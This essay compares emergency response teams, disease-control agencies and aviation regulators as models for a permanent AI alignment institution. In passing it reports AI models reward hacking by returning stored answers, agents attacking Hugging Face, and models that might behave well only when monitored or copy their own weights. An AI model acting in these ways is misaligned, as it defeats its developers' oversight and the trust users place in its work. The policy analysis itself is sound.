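In *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as their main example. A phishing email is an ordinary request to open a link or an attachment. The malicious part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model that writes the email has no access to. A developer could make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model is ordinary synthetic biology.

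Better alignment doesn't help here, because the attacker never has to defeat the model's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defenses where the attack arrives. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious addresses, which engineers have been improving for a couple of decades. This work is permanent even if the models stop changing, because attackers will look for new places to use the models.

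The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. It also accepts that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, in any setting. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) responds that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Because the original essay already makes exceptions, this response corrects its title more than its argument.

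Safety engineers already work the way Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Frontier model researchers more often study dangers that are not specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

The focus on setting is least convincing for that danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in ways the company had not anticipated, so a filter for malicious users would not have helped. Stronger confinement might have stopped the agents, but a model with such tendencies has them wherever it is run.

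Even where the claim holds, it leaves largely open who should do the permanent work. Email providers already filter phishing, and health regulators already oversee medical devices. A government persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might reasonably put AI specialists into twenty existing agencies instead of founding a new one.

### Is alignment research still necessary?

The leading objection beneath Casper's essay came from Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher in Boston, who also drew the comparison with biosafety laboratories. Byrnes first denied that his colleagues think a technical solution would be enough, since they talk about governance all the time. Casper replied that he was judging people by what they do, and that much of the field acts as if alignment were enough. Byrnes then pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, had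 left technical work for governance, and that major funders and career advisers supported both. Another commenter told Casper that they do technical research but direct almost all their donations to governance. Byrnes made the stronger argument, because Casper's examples were people who work on alignment methods, and people can specialize in one part of a problem without thinking it is the whole problem.

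Byrnes's more important claim was that alignment is necessary. If nobody solves it, he wrote, more and more people will get hold of a profitable recipe for building powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die. Casper's own premise that AI will spread supports this claim, since the spread is more dangerous if even well-meaning users can't control the systems. Byrnes sees only two ways to avoid extinction. Either nobody ever builds superintelligence, or researchers develop adequate safety practices and somebody ensures that everyone who matters follows them.

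Casper replied that current methods are probably good enough. Byrnes called this a coherent but separate position that deserved its own essay. He was right to treat it separately, because Casper's argument about misuse shows that governments need lasting institutions even if alignment succeeds, without showing that it has succeeded. Casper's claim that few disasters begin with people who follow best practice is reassuring only if best practice works on the systems they are building, and Byrnes expects future AI to be much harder to align than today's.

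The Hugging Face attack makes Casper's optimism harder to defend. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote afterward that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. Casper could reply that the attack was another failure of practice because OpenAI should have confined its agents better, but a developer that has to rely on confinement has not solved alignment.

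In his interview with Shapira, Casper said that alignment research gets too much attention and that he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning systems smarter than humans, including efforts to automate that research with AI. His reason is the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal consumption by making engines cheaper to run. Similarly, if alignment makes each powerful system less risky, companies may build and deploy so many more that the total risk rises.

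Suppose better alignment halves the risk from each deployment. Total risk still falls if companies respond with 50 percent more deployments, and rises only if they more than double them. Casper finds it hard to see how AI could be a case where total risk falls, but he offers no measurement. The argument is also weaker for a public crash program than for research inside a company, because a government could require companies that use the methods it pays for to limit deployment.

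Casper makes an exception for safeguards that remove dangerous abilities from a model, his technical specialty. If researchers could make such safeguards in openly available models ten times harder to undo, he might consider the technical problems sufficiently solved and move entirely to governance. So even a leading advocate of permanent institutions has something like an end point for part of the research.

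### How long will the danger last?

One commenter expected the critical period to last a few decades at most. The commenter reasoned that people will either fail to control powerful AI, in which case their institutions won't matter, or succeed and use it to solve the coordination problems that now look permanent.

Casper took this to assume that ordinary institutions would lose control to a small regime. He thought that was unlikely and said such views make it easy to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied assuming it, and argued that smarter actors can solve most coordination problems and that AI would change institutions as the internet and widespread democracy did. Casper apologized for implying that the commenter wanted institutions to lose control, but he did not answer the point about intelligence.

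*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, rejects the idea that people who succeed at alignment can simply use AI to solve everything else. It predicts that AI capable of replacing human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development, and it recommends preparing for challenges beyond alignment. If so, institutions will have the most to do just when the commenter expects them to become obsolete. The commenter may still be right about the longer run, since institutions that AI has transformed might not resemble anything a government could found now.

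The disagreement is partly about how risk is spread over time. Casper told Shapira that he puts the probability of doom at 5 to 10 percent. He accepts that there will be a period of acute risk, but expects the yearly risk of extinction to peak low and decline gradually. A risk of 2 percent a year for five years, for example, adds up to about 10 percent. A risk of 0.2 percent a year for fifty years produces almost the same total, but about nine-tenths of it would come after a five-year program had closed. The program's methods could still help then if somebody kept applying them.

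Casper's picture also depends on AI changing the world slowly. He thinks years will pass between when AI can automate a great deal of work and when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a similar view in later work on AI as a "normal technology", where they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

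Shapira thinks the deepest disagreement is about whether people would get to retry after a failure. Aviation regulators, for example, learn from crashes, which works because most people survive any one crash. Shapira expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to be final. Casper thinks there will be more room for error, and adds that even a sudden catastrophe would probably come from somebody who ignored known safeguards. If Shapira is right, a permanent institution could still help by enforcing safeguards before the failure, but only if researchers had already found safeguards that work. The institution would therefore need early results from something like a crash program.

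### Slow agencies and captured agencies

The usual objection to permanent agencies is that they become slow or come to serve the firms they oversee. The second problem, known as regulatory capture, rarely requires bribery, because an agency needs the companies' information and expertise, its officials may hope to work for them later, and the companies keep lobbying after the public has lost interest. Critics of aviation regulation often point to how much US regulators relied on Boeing when they certified the 737 MAX.

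AI companies are in an unusually strong position because they own the models and have most of the expertise. They can also influence which problems governments take seriously. After the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the research program AlgoSoc (2023) wrote that the policy discussion looked increasingly like "safety washing", a display of concern that changes little. Casper worries that alignment research similarly lets companies advertise their work on safety without questioning their business models.

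The best reply is that a crash program would have the same problem and fewer defenses against it. It would need the same companies' models, and many of its researchers would come from those companies and expect to go back. A permanent agency can train its own experts and use legal powers to demand access. A government can also separate the people who investigate accidents from the people who approve products, so that nobody investigates their own decision. Casper would add taxes and legal liability, and liability would let injured people go to court even when a regulator does nothing.

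Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that found one it couldn't prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. But they warn that outsiders have interests too. Until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on whether language models could help make biological weapons came from groups funded by a few effective altruism organizations. An agency must therefore be independent of its allies as well as the industry. Even with these measures, permanence has a particular disadvantage, because it gives companies decades to wear an agency down.

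The objection that permanent institutions are slow is harder to answer. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that many proposals for regulation don't address the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, one of the models involved was unreleased, so an agency that inspected only finished products would not yet have examined it. A useful agency would need authority over internal testing and staff who could exercise that authority within days.

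Casper's answer is to slow the companies down. He supports a pause and says he would happily make AI development ten times slower if he could. An agency that took two years to write a rule would then be much less of a problem. But in June 2026 he considered treaties to slow AI politically out of reach until a major incident changed the debate. If he is right, governments that want a capable agency in place when the incident happens have to hire its staff and grant its legal powers beforehand, while AI development is still fast.

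## How emergency response teams, disease-control agencies and aviation regulators work

Advocates of permanent institutions for AI usually have existing ones in mind. Computer emergency response teams handle flaws in software that people already use. Disease-control agencies monitor populations for outbreaks, and aviation regulators decide which aircraft may fly. All three have lasted for decades and learned much of what they know from failures. An alignment body could copy much from each, but they all depend on conditions that AI may not meet.

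### One software flaw, from report to fix

On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student's program, later called the Morris worm, began copying itself between computers on the early internet. It infected about 6,000 machines, according to Claims Journal (2015). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that the internet had roughly 60,000 at the time. The network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM. Researchers at several universities analyzed the worm, while William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at DARPA, checked their fixes and distributed them.

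Neither man wanted to do that again, and both expected more attacks as the internet grew, so they recommended a permanent team. On November 14, twelve days after the worm appeared, DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed to start one. A government can evidently found a standing institution quickly after a frightening incident.

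DARPA (1988) reasoned that computers and networks varied too much for any single organization to keep enough experts in-house. The new CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) would instead maintain a list of contacts and organize their work in an emergency. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, and the forum that links them later had 313 member teams in 68 countries, according to Communications of the ACM. Scherlis considers this arrangement better than one big team, which he thinks nobody would have trusted enough.

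CERT/CC now spends much of its time on flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The person who finds a flaw reports it in confidence. CERT/CC's staff check the report and may turn it down if the flaw is minor or they are short of time. They then contact the vendor and set a publication date, typically 45 days after they first tried to make contact. Before then, they help the vendor develop and test a patch, and they warn other companies whose products contain the same flaw. Either CERT/CC or the vendor gives the flaw a number from CVE, a shared catalog, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. On the publication date, CERT/CC publishes a description of the flaw and advice on how to fix it.

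For example, in 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw in some graphics chips that let one program read data another had left behind in a small, fast area of memory. A spy program on a shared machine could use the flaw to reconstruct somebody else's conversation with a language model. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) gives the timeline. The firm reported the flaw to CERT/CC on September 8, 2023. Three days later CERT/CC began contacting chip makers, with December 11 as the provisional publication date. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within the week, and Nvidia confirmed by the end of the month that its chips were not affected. In November the vendors wanted more time, so Trail of Bits moved publication to January 16, 2024. Apple first replied three days before publication.

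CERT/CC then published its note under the number CVE-2023-4969. Google updated its laptop operating system the same day, and Qualcomm had a patch for some devices. Apple's newest processors contained a fix, but a MacBook Air still leaked when Trail of Bits retested it the week before. AMD was still working on the problem. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's remedy, a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears the memory between them.

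Four months of coordination produced only a partial fix, even though the engineers knew in principle that they had to erase the memory before the next program could read it. CERT/CC could not order Apple to respond or AMD to work faster. Its main leverage is that it will publish a flaw whether or not the vendor cooperates, so a vendor that ignores CERT/CC risks having customers learn of the flaw while there is no patch.

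### An emergency team for AI

The Software Engineering Institute started a similar team for AI, known as AISIRT, in August 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes its job as responding to security threats and incidents that involve AI and leading research on them. The team concentrates on systems that defense and national-security organizations use. After about six months, its leaders said that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing procedures mostly work for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. They also said that complex AI systems are harder to diagnose, that the tools for finding their flaws did not exist yet, and that at least a fifth of the team's structure would have to change.

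The first lesson holds for most of the flaws that reach such teams. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* sorted about 128,000 entries from the CVE catalog for 2021 to 2025 and found that about 2,000 of them, or 1.57 percent, involved AI. Two-thirds of those were ordinary flaws in the software around a model, and only about 670 concerned attacks on AI itself.

Misalignment is a different kind of problem from a software vulnerability. If METR had reported to CERT/CC in 2025 that o3 was returning stored answers, the staff would have had trouble confirming it in the usual way, because the model cheated in only some runs. They could have assigned a number to that version of o3, but other developers' models might have the same tendency if their training rewards the same behavior. Above all, OpenAI had no line of code to correct. It could retrain the model, filter its output or withdraw it,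 but GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated a year later.

A 45-day embargo on disclosing a flaw makes sense if a patch will probably be ready by then. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, the embargo keeps users from learning about it for no clear benefit, but publication may show attackers what to exploit. AI developers' closest equivalent to a patch is to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. That works only if the earlier version was better and the developer controls every copy.

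*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) argues that machine learning needs its own reporting process. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behavior that can lead to a violation of a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one. Reward hacking easily fits this definition. But the 12 systems differed in which reports they accepted and how they classified them. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most importantly, recipients did not share reports with other developers by default, so anyone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to notify each company.

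Longpre and colleagues built a form that sends a standardized report to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and AISIRT staff will review the reports that reach them, and can assign CVE numbers and notify everyone who uses the faulty system. AI therefore has the reporting and coordination parts of an emergency response system. Emergency response also depends on fixes that vendors can install, which exist for flaws such as leaky memory but not for a model's tendency to cheat.

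Using the form is voluntary, and legal duties to report are still narrow. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including five days for a serious security breach, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer. Longpre and colleagues also cite Article 73 of the Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk systems such as those in hiring or medicine. But the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the article applies to little for now.

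Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. California's definition covers loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No current law comes closer to requiring developers to report misalignment. But the definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it began in an internal test and injured nobody.

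### Watching a population for outbreaks

Disease-control agencies look for problems through surveillance, the continuous collection of health data, whereas response teams mostly wait for someone to report a problem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which grew out of a wartime malaria program, coordinates surveillance with state and local health departments.

In the late summer of 2006, people in several states fell ill with a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. A doctor who sees one patient cannot tell whether the case is part of an outbreak, but public laboratories in every state were analyzing patients' bacteria by the same method and uploading the DNA fingerprints to the CDC's PulseNet network. On September 8, Wisconsin's epidemiologists told the CDC about a small cluster of infections and posted its fingerprint. Oregon also noticed a cluster. By September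 12, CDC laboratory staff had confirmed that the Wisconsin patients shared a strain and had found the same strain in other states.

Meanwhile, health workers asked patients what they had eaten. By September 13 both states suspected fresh spinach, and the next day the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Americans not to eat bagged spinach. The main processor announced a recall a day later. About 200 people in 26 states fell ill and at least three died. Investigators used codes on leftover bags to trace the spinach to a field in California. They found the same strain nearby in cattle and wild pig droppings, but never established how it had reached the leaves.

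The officials did not need to know that to stop the outbreak. This is encouraging for AI, since nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside a large model. The CDC has sometimes acted with even less knowledge. In 1976 pneumonia killed 29 people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and the agency needed almost six months to find the bacterium that caused it. Once it had a test, it checked blood samples from unexplained outbreaks in 1965 and 1968 and identified the cause of those too.

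An alignment agency that worked this way would monitor models after release:

- **Surveillance.** Developers would search samples of their models' activity for warning signs, such as tampering with tests or switching off logs, and send the results to the agency in a standard format.
- **Laboratory confirmation.** The agency would try to reproduce the behavior under controlled conditions and check whether other companies' models did the same.
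- **Field investigation.** Its staff would visit the developer and look for the cause in the training data, the reward or a recent update.
- **Guidance.** The agency would tell users which tasks or permissions to withhold from the model until somebody had a remedy.

It would also keep old records, so that a test from 2028 could explain an incident from 2026. Parts of this already exist. METR can confirm a tendency in models it gets to examine, but it does not see what millions of users see. There is also no common method of fingerprinting behavior. PulseNet works because laboratories in Oregon and Wisconsin describe the same strain in the same way. Longpre and colleagues found that AI reporting systems, by contrast, use incompatible categories.

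The comparison is weaker on timing. An infection usually spreads from person to person or from one shipment of food to the next, which gives investigators a few days to act while most people are still unexposed. A new model may reach millions of users in a day with the same flaw in every copy. But if the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within minutes, much faster than shops can clear spinach from their shelves. It cannot withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

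A harder problem is that a capable model might recognize when somebody is monitoring it and misbehave only at other times, which bacteria do not do. The closest medical parallel is a carrier without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. British planners had prepared for that disease and did not anticipate how readily people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A monitoring system designed around the misbehavior that AI models have shown so far could similarly miss a new kind.

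### How aviation became safe

Aviation regulation is the only one of these models that keeps a product out of use until someone has shown it to be safe. In the United States, a manufacturer must get each new design certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company and the agency agree on which standards apply and how the company will show that it meets them. Analyses, ground tests and flight tests follow. Significant changes to the design go through the same process.

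For large airliners, the usual target is that any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can show this through test flights alone. After *n* hours without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Getting to one in a billion would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Engineers instead work out how often each part fails and calculate the effects of combined failures. They also design the aircraft so that no single failure can be catastrophic.

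After an aircraft enters service, airlines and manufacturers must report accidents, serious incidents and many kinds of defect. Crews can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. It was created because of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a chart and an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and reported it to their company, which had no established way of warning other airlines. AI developers are in much the same position today, because a flaw report usually stays with the company that receives it.

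The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), rather than the FAA, leads crash investigations. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticize the FAA. The board can demand evidence and testimony, but its recommendations are not binding. The FAA must respond to each one it receives but may refuse to adopt it.

Flying became much safer while these arrangements were in place. A 2014 study by the insurer Allianz put the fatal accident rate for American operators at 40 per million departures in 1959. The rate fell below two within ten years and was about 0.1 at the time of the study. The 1959 figure is less reliable than the later ones because it comes from a small number of jet flights, but the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague found a similar trend worldwide. One passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for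 every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, which makes flying about 39 times safer by that measure. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts account for part of the improvement, and nobody can say exactly how much regulation contributed.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough specialists to check everything itself, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, showed how this can fail. They killed 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

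MCAS could fail so badly because Boeing had classified a malfunction as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognize it and respond within seconds. Staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act for it knew about this, but the investigators found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the authorized employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

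An international panel of aviation authorities had found in 2019 that the FAA was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying the MCAS software were adequate. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA never assessed the final version as a whole. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say in which individuals could act for it and prohibited interference with their work.

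These findings matter for AI because developers already do most of the safety testing of their own models. A new AI regulator would probably have to delegate more than the FAA does, since it would have fewer experts and less experience. The investigations suggest that delegation is most dangerous when the product changes late, when the regulator does not understand the change, and when the people checking the product fear for their careers. All three could easily happen at a company that trains a new model every few months. An AI regulator could reduce these risks somewhat by choosing the staff who test on its behalf, hearing from them directly and repeating a sample of their tests.

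Independent investigation would be easier to copy. An AI accident board would need the right to obtain logs, model weights and testimony, and would need to be separate from the agency that approved the model. It could start work without an agreed standard for alignment, because it would investigate incidents that had already happened.

Certification is the part of aviation regulation that AI developers cannot yet copy. An aircraft consists of parts with known failure rates, but nobody can calculate a model's behavior from its components, so developers have to rely on testing. To show with 95% confidence that a model acts catastrophically in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tasks without such a failure. This is feasible because a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once. But the result is meaningful only if the test tasks resemble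 real ones and the model behaves no better in tests than in use. Aircraft certification does not face the second problem, because an aircraft cannot detect that it is being tested.

### Powers to order and powers to ask

The table compares the legal powers of these bodies with those of the first government institutes for AI safety.

| Body | What it can compel | What it can only request | What it learns from |
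|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Nothing, though it can publish without a vendor's consent | Replies and patches | Tens of thousands of published software flaws a year |
| CDC | Quarantine or isolation of some travelers, for a short list of diseases | Case data from states, and their permission to investigate | Frequent outbreaks that affect a small part of the population |
| FAA | Certification, design changes, inspections and groundings | Voluntary reports of mistakes | Tests, defects and near misses |
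| NTSB | Evidence and testimony | Adoption of its recommendations | Accidents and serious incidents |
| First AI safety institutes | Nothing | Access to models | Mostly tests |

The CDC has limited legal authority. State laws, not federal ones, require doctors and laboratories to report diseases, and the agency's field investigators normally go to a state only when its health department invites them. Even the FDA could not order a recall during the spinach outbreak, because Congress did not give it that power for most foods until 2011.

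*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes shared a technical focus on advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the AI Act. The bills before Congress in late 2026 would bring the United States closer to the aviation model by letting the government block a dangerous release.

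CERT/CC has managed for more than three decades without the power to compel vendors to fix flaws. Vendors cooperate largely because they want the flaws fixed too, since a flaw gives criminals a way to attack paying customers and a patch rarely makes the product worse. AI developers have a similar interest in fixing reward hacking, which annoys customers. They have much less interest in fixing a tendency that customers like, such as flattery, or one that can't be fixed without making the model slower or less capable. An alignment body that could only ask developers to fix problems would probably succeed with those like reward hacking and struggle with the others.

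An agency with the legal power to act may not use it. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

### Learning from failures that people survive

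Each of these systems needs regular failures that are serious enough to notice and small enough to recover from. Software provides the most, with 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025, or about 70 a day. The number is rising as AI gets better at finding flaws. In July 2026 more than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on the subject, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Disease agencies get regular practice from outbreaks of food poisoning that most patients survive. Aviation regulators once learned mainly from crashes, but now depend much more on near misses because fatal crashes are so rare.

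A near miss is useful only if the right people hear about it. The 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia had suffered the same malfunction on its previous flight, the night before. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. But their report left out much of what had happened, and mechanics cleared the aircraft for the morning flight. Nobody gave the next crew the information they needed, although it had been available for several hours.

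Stephen Casper and Liron Shapira disagree over whether people would get to retry, and part of their disagreement is whether catastrophic AI failures will have near misses of this kind. There is some evidence that they will, since o3's cheating was easy to spot, and OpenAI and Hugging Face both survived the July attack and could study it. If dangerous tendencies usually appear first in weaker systems, institutions can learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives.

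That may stop being true for systems capable enough to hide what they are doing. Developers correct the bad behavior they detect, so what remains will tend to be behavior their monitoring misses, much as an antibiotic that kills most of an infection can leave the resistant bacteria behind. A long period without incidents could mean either that the models are safe or that the monitoring has stopped working. The FAA wasted a second chance to act on a mechanical fault that it could find, but an AI regulator might be unable to find the fault and might not get a second chance.

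Time is another constraint. Aviation took decades and thousands of deaths to reach its present safety record, and no single accident threatened the passengers of every other airline. Frontier AI developers may release several models in the time it takes to investigate one serious air crash. Even if AI failures are survivable, an institution that investigates them at that pace could still be studying a model after people have stopped using it.

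Institutions that cannot wait for failures can imagine them in advance. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to write a varied set of scenarios and work out what response each would require. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, governments would need to know who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let it shut the computers down. In a small trial, the researchers judged that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber emergency without special preparation, but were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 government capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of the 12, so a single gap could defeat the response.

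The researchers treat these results as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did most of the judging themselves. Imagined failures also reflect the fears of the people who imagine them. For example, the United States once used 15 national scenarios to plan for all kinds of emergencies, and 12 of them were about terrorism.

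## The case for starting fast and staying permanent

Several permanent institutions began in a hurry. DARPA agreed to start CERT/CC twelve days after the Morris worm appeared, and the CDC grew out of a wartime campaign against mosquitoes. Some people who worry about advanced AI would combine speed and permanence deliberately, either by turning an emergency effort into a lasting institution or by letting a permanent agency run time-limited projects.

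A government that starts with an emergency program and later makes it permanent doesn't have to decide in advance how long the problem will last. If dangerous systems arrive within three years, work will at least have started. If each new generation of models reopens the question of alignment, there will still be people working on it. But an emergency body depends on borrowed staff and a general sense of alarm, and both can disappear before anyone has passed a law or found a regular budget. The case therefore depends on whether emergency programs can be successfully turned into permanent institutions.

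### What became of three wartime programs

The Manhattan Project had no successor ready when Japan surrendered in August 1945. The Army kept running the laboratories while Congress argued over who should control them, and a bill that would have given the military a large role stalled after many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on January 1, 1947. It inherited Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Hanford and other sites, along with about 38,000 contractor employees, and had a legal monopoly on the material for bombs. Los Alamos still designs and maintains nuclear weapons almost eighty years later.

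The long wait did some damage. Many scientists went back to their universities, and in April 1947 the commission told Truman that the country had no assembled bombs. Congress later made the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics said it was too close to the industry to police it, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. An alignment program that turned into a regulator could have a similar conflict, because its staff would be judging methods they had invented.

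The CDC came from a much simpler conversion. In 1942 the US Public Health Service set up Malaria Control in War Areas in Atlanta, because many of the Army's training camps were in the malarial South. Its workers drained ditches and killed mosquito larvae around the camps. On July 1, 1946, the health service renamed it the Communicable Disease Center and gave it other infectious diseases to work on. The center had fewer than 400 employees, and more than half still worked on malaria.

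By the early 1950s malaria had stopped spreading in the United States. The center would have closed if fighting malaria had still been its only purpose, but by then it had found another. In 1951 Alexander Langmuir, its chief epidemiologist, used fears of biological attack during the Korean War to start the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trained young doctors to investigate outbreaks. The new program was useful, but an organization that looks for new work when its first task is nearly done will not always find something as useful.

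The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) closed after the Second World War. President Roosevelt had created it in 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush, and it paid universities and companies to develop radar, the proximity fuze and methods for producing penicillin. Bush considered it a wartime body and began planning to close it well before the war ended. In July 1945 he proposed a permanent civilian foundation for research. President Truman vetoed one version in 1947 because the foundation's director would not have answered to him, and Congress created the National Science Foundation only in 1950. By then the Navy had opened its own research office, and the National Institutes of Health had taken over some of the OSRD's medical contracts, which began its large grants program.

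Even so, the OSRD had lasting effects. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions from its more than 2,000 contracts. They compared how much wartime support each county received in each technology with how much people there later patented in it. Counties that had received more support in a technology developed larger clusters in it, with more high-tech companies and jobs, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted toward the technologies the OSRD had funded. Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence mainly to self-reinforcing growth, as companies and skilled workers gather where others already are.

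This is the best statistical evidence that a temporary research program can have permanent effects without a permanent organization. Bush's office may have chosen places that would have grown anyway, a concern the two economists address by looking at patenting before the war. A more serious problem for the comparison with alignment is that patents measure invention, and companies and the military kept buying radar and electronics after 1945. Nobody knows whether alignment research would attract such customers once public money stopped.

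### Temporary projects inside a permanent agency

DARPA avoids the handover problem by keeping the agency and replacing the projects. The Eisenhower administration founded it, as ARPA, in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Within about two years it had lost most of its space work to NASA and the armed services. It turned to other problems, including missile defense, detecting nuclear tests and, from 1962, computing.

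The agency has about 100 program managers, who typically stay for three to five years. Each runs a few programs through contracts with companies and universities, so DARPA has no large laboratory to keep busy when a program ends. Before a program starts, its manager has to answer questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. These include how long the work will take, what it will cost, and which tests would show success halfway through and at the end. The answers give each program something like an end condition, within an agency that has none.

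DARPA's competition for driverless vehicles shows how this works when the goal is clear. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest, and the best vehicle travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. DARPA held its last contest in 2007, on streets at a disused air base. Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own self-driving project in 2009.

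An alignment agency could similarly pay for a three-year attempt to stop models from tampering with their tests, close it if it failed, and still be there to examine the next generation of models. But it could not count on a company like Google to adopt the result, because a developer may not want a method that slows its model down. The agency would then need a regulator to require the method, or enough money to make it cheap.

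Britain has copied the DARPA pattern with its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Parliament founded ARIA through a 2022 act that bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which aims at AI with mathematical guarantees about its behavior, began with £59 million. That was about four times the initial budget of UK AISI's Alignment Project, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025).

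### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

UK AISI is the clearest case of an emergency AI effort that became a lasting body. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and said it would be modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which was set up in April 2020 under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham and ordered several COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The new taskforce also had an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and reported directly to the prime minister.

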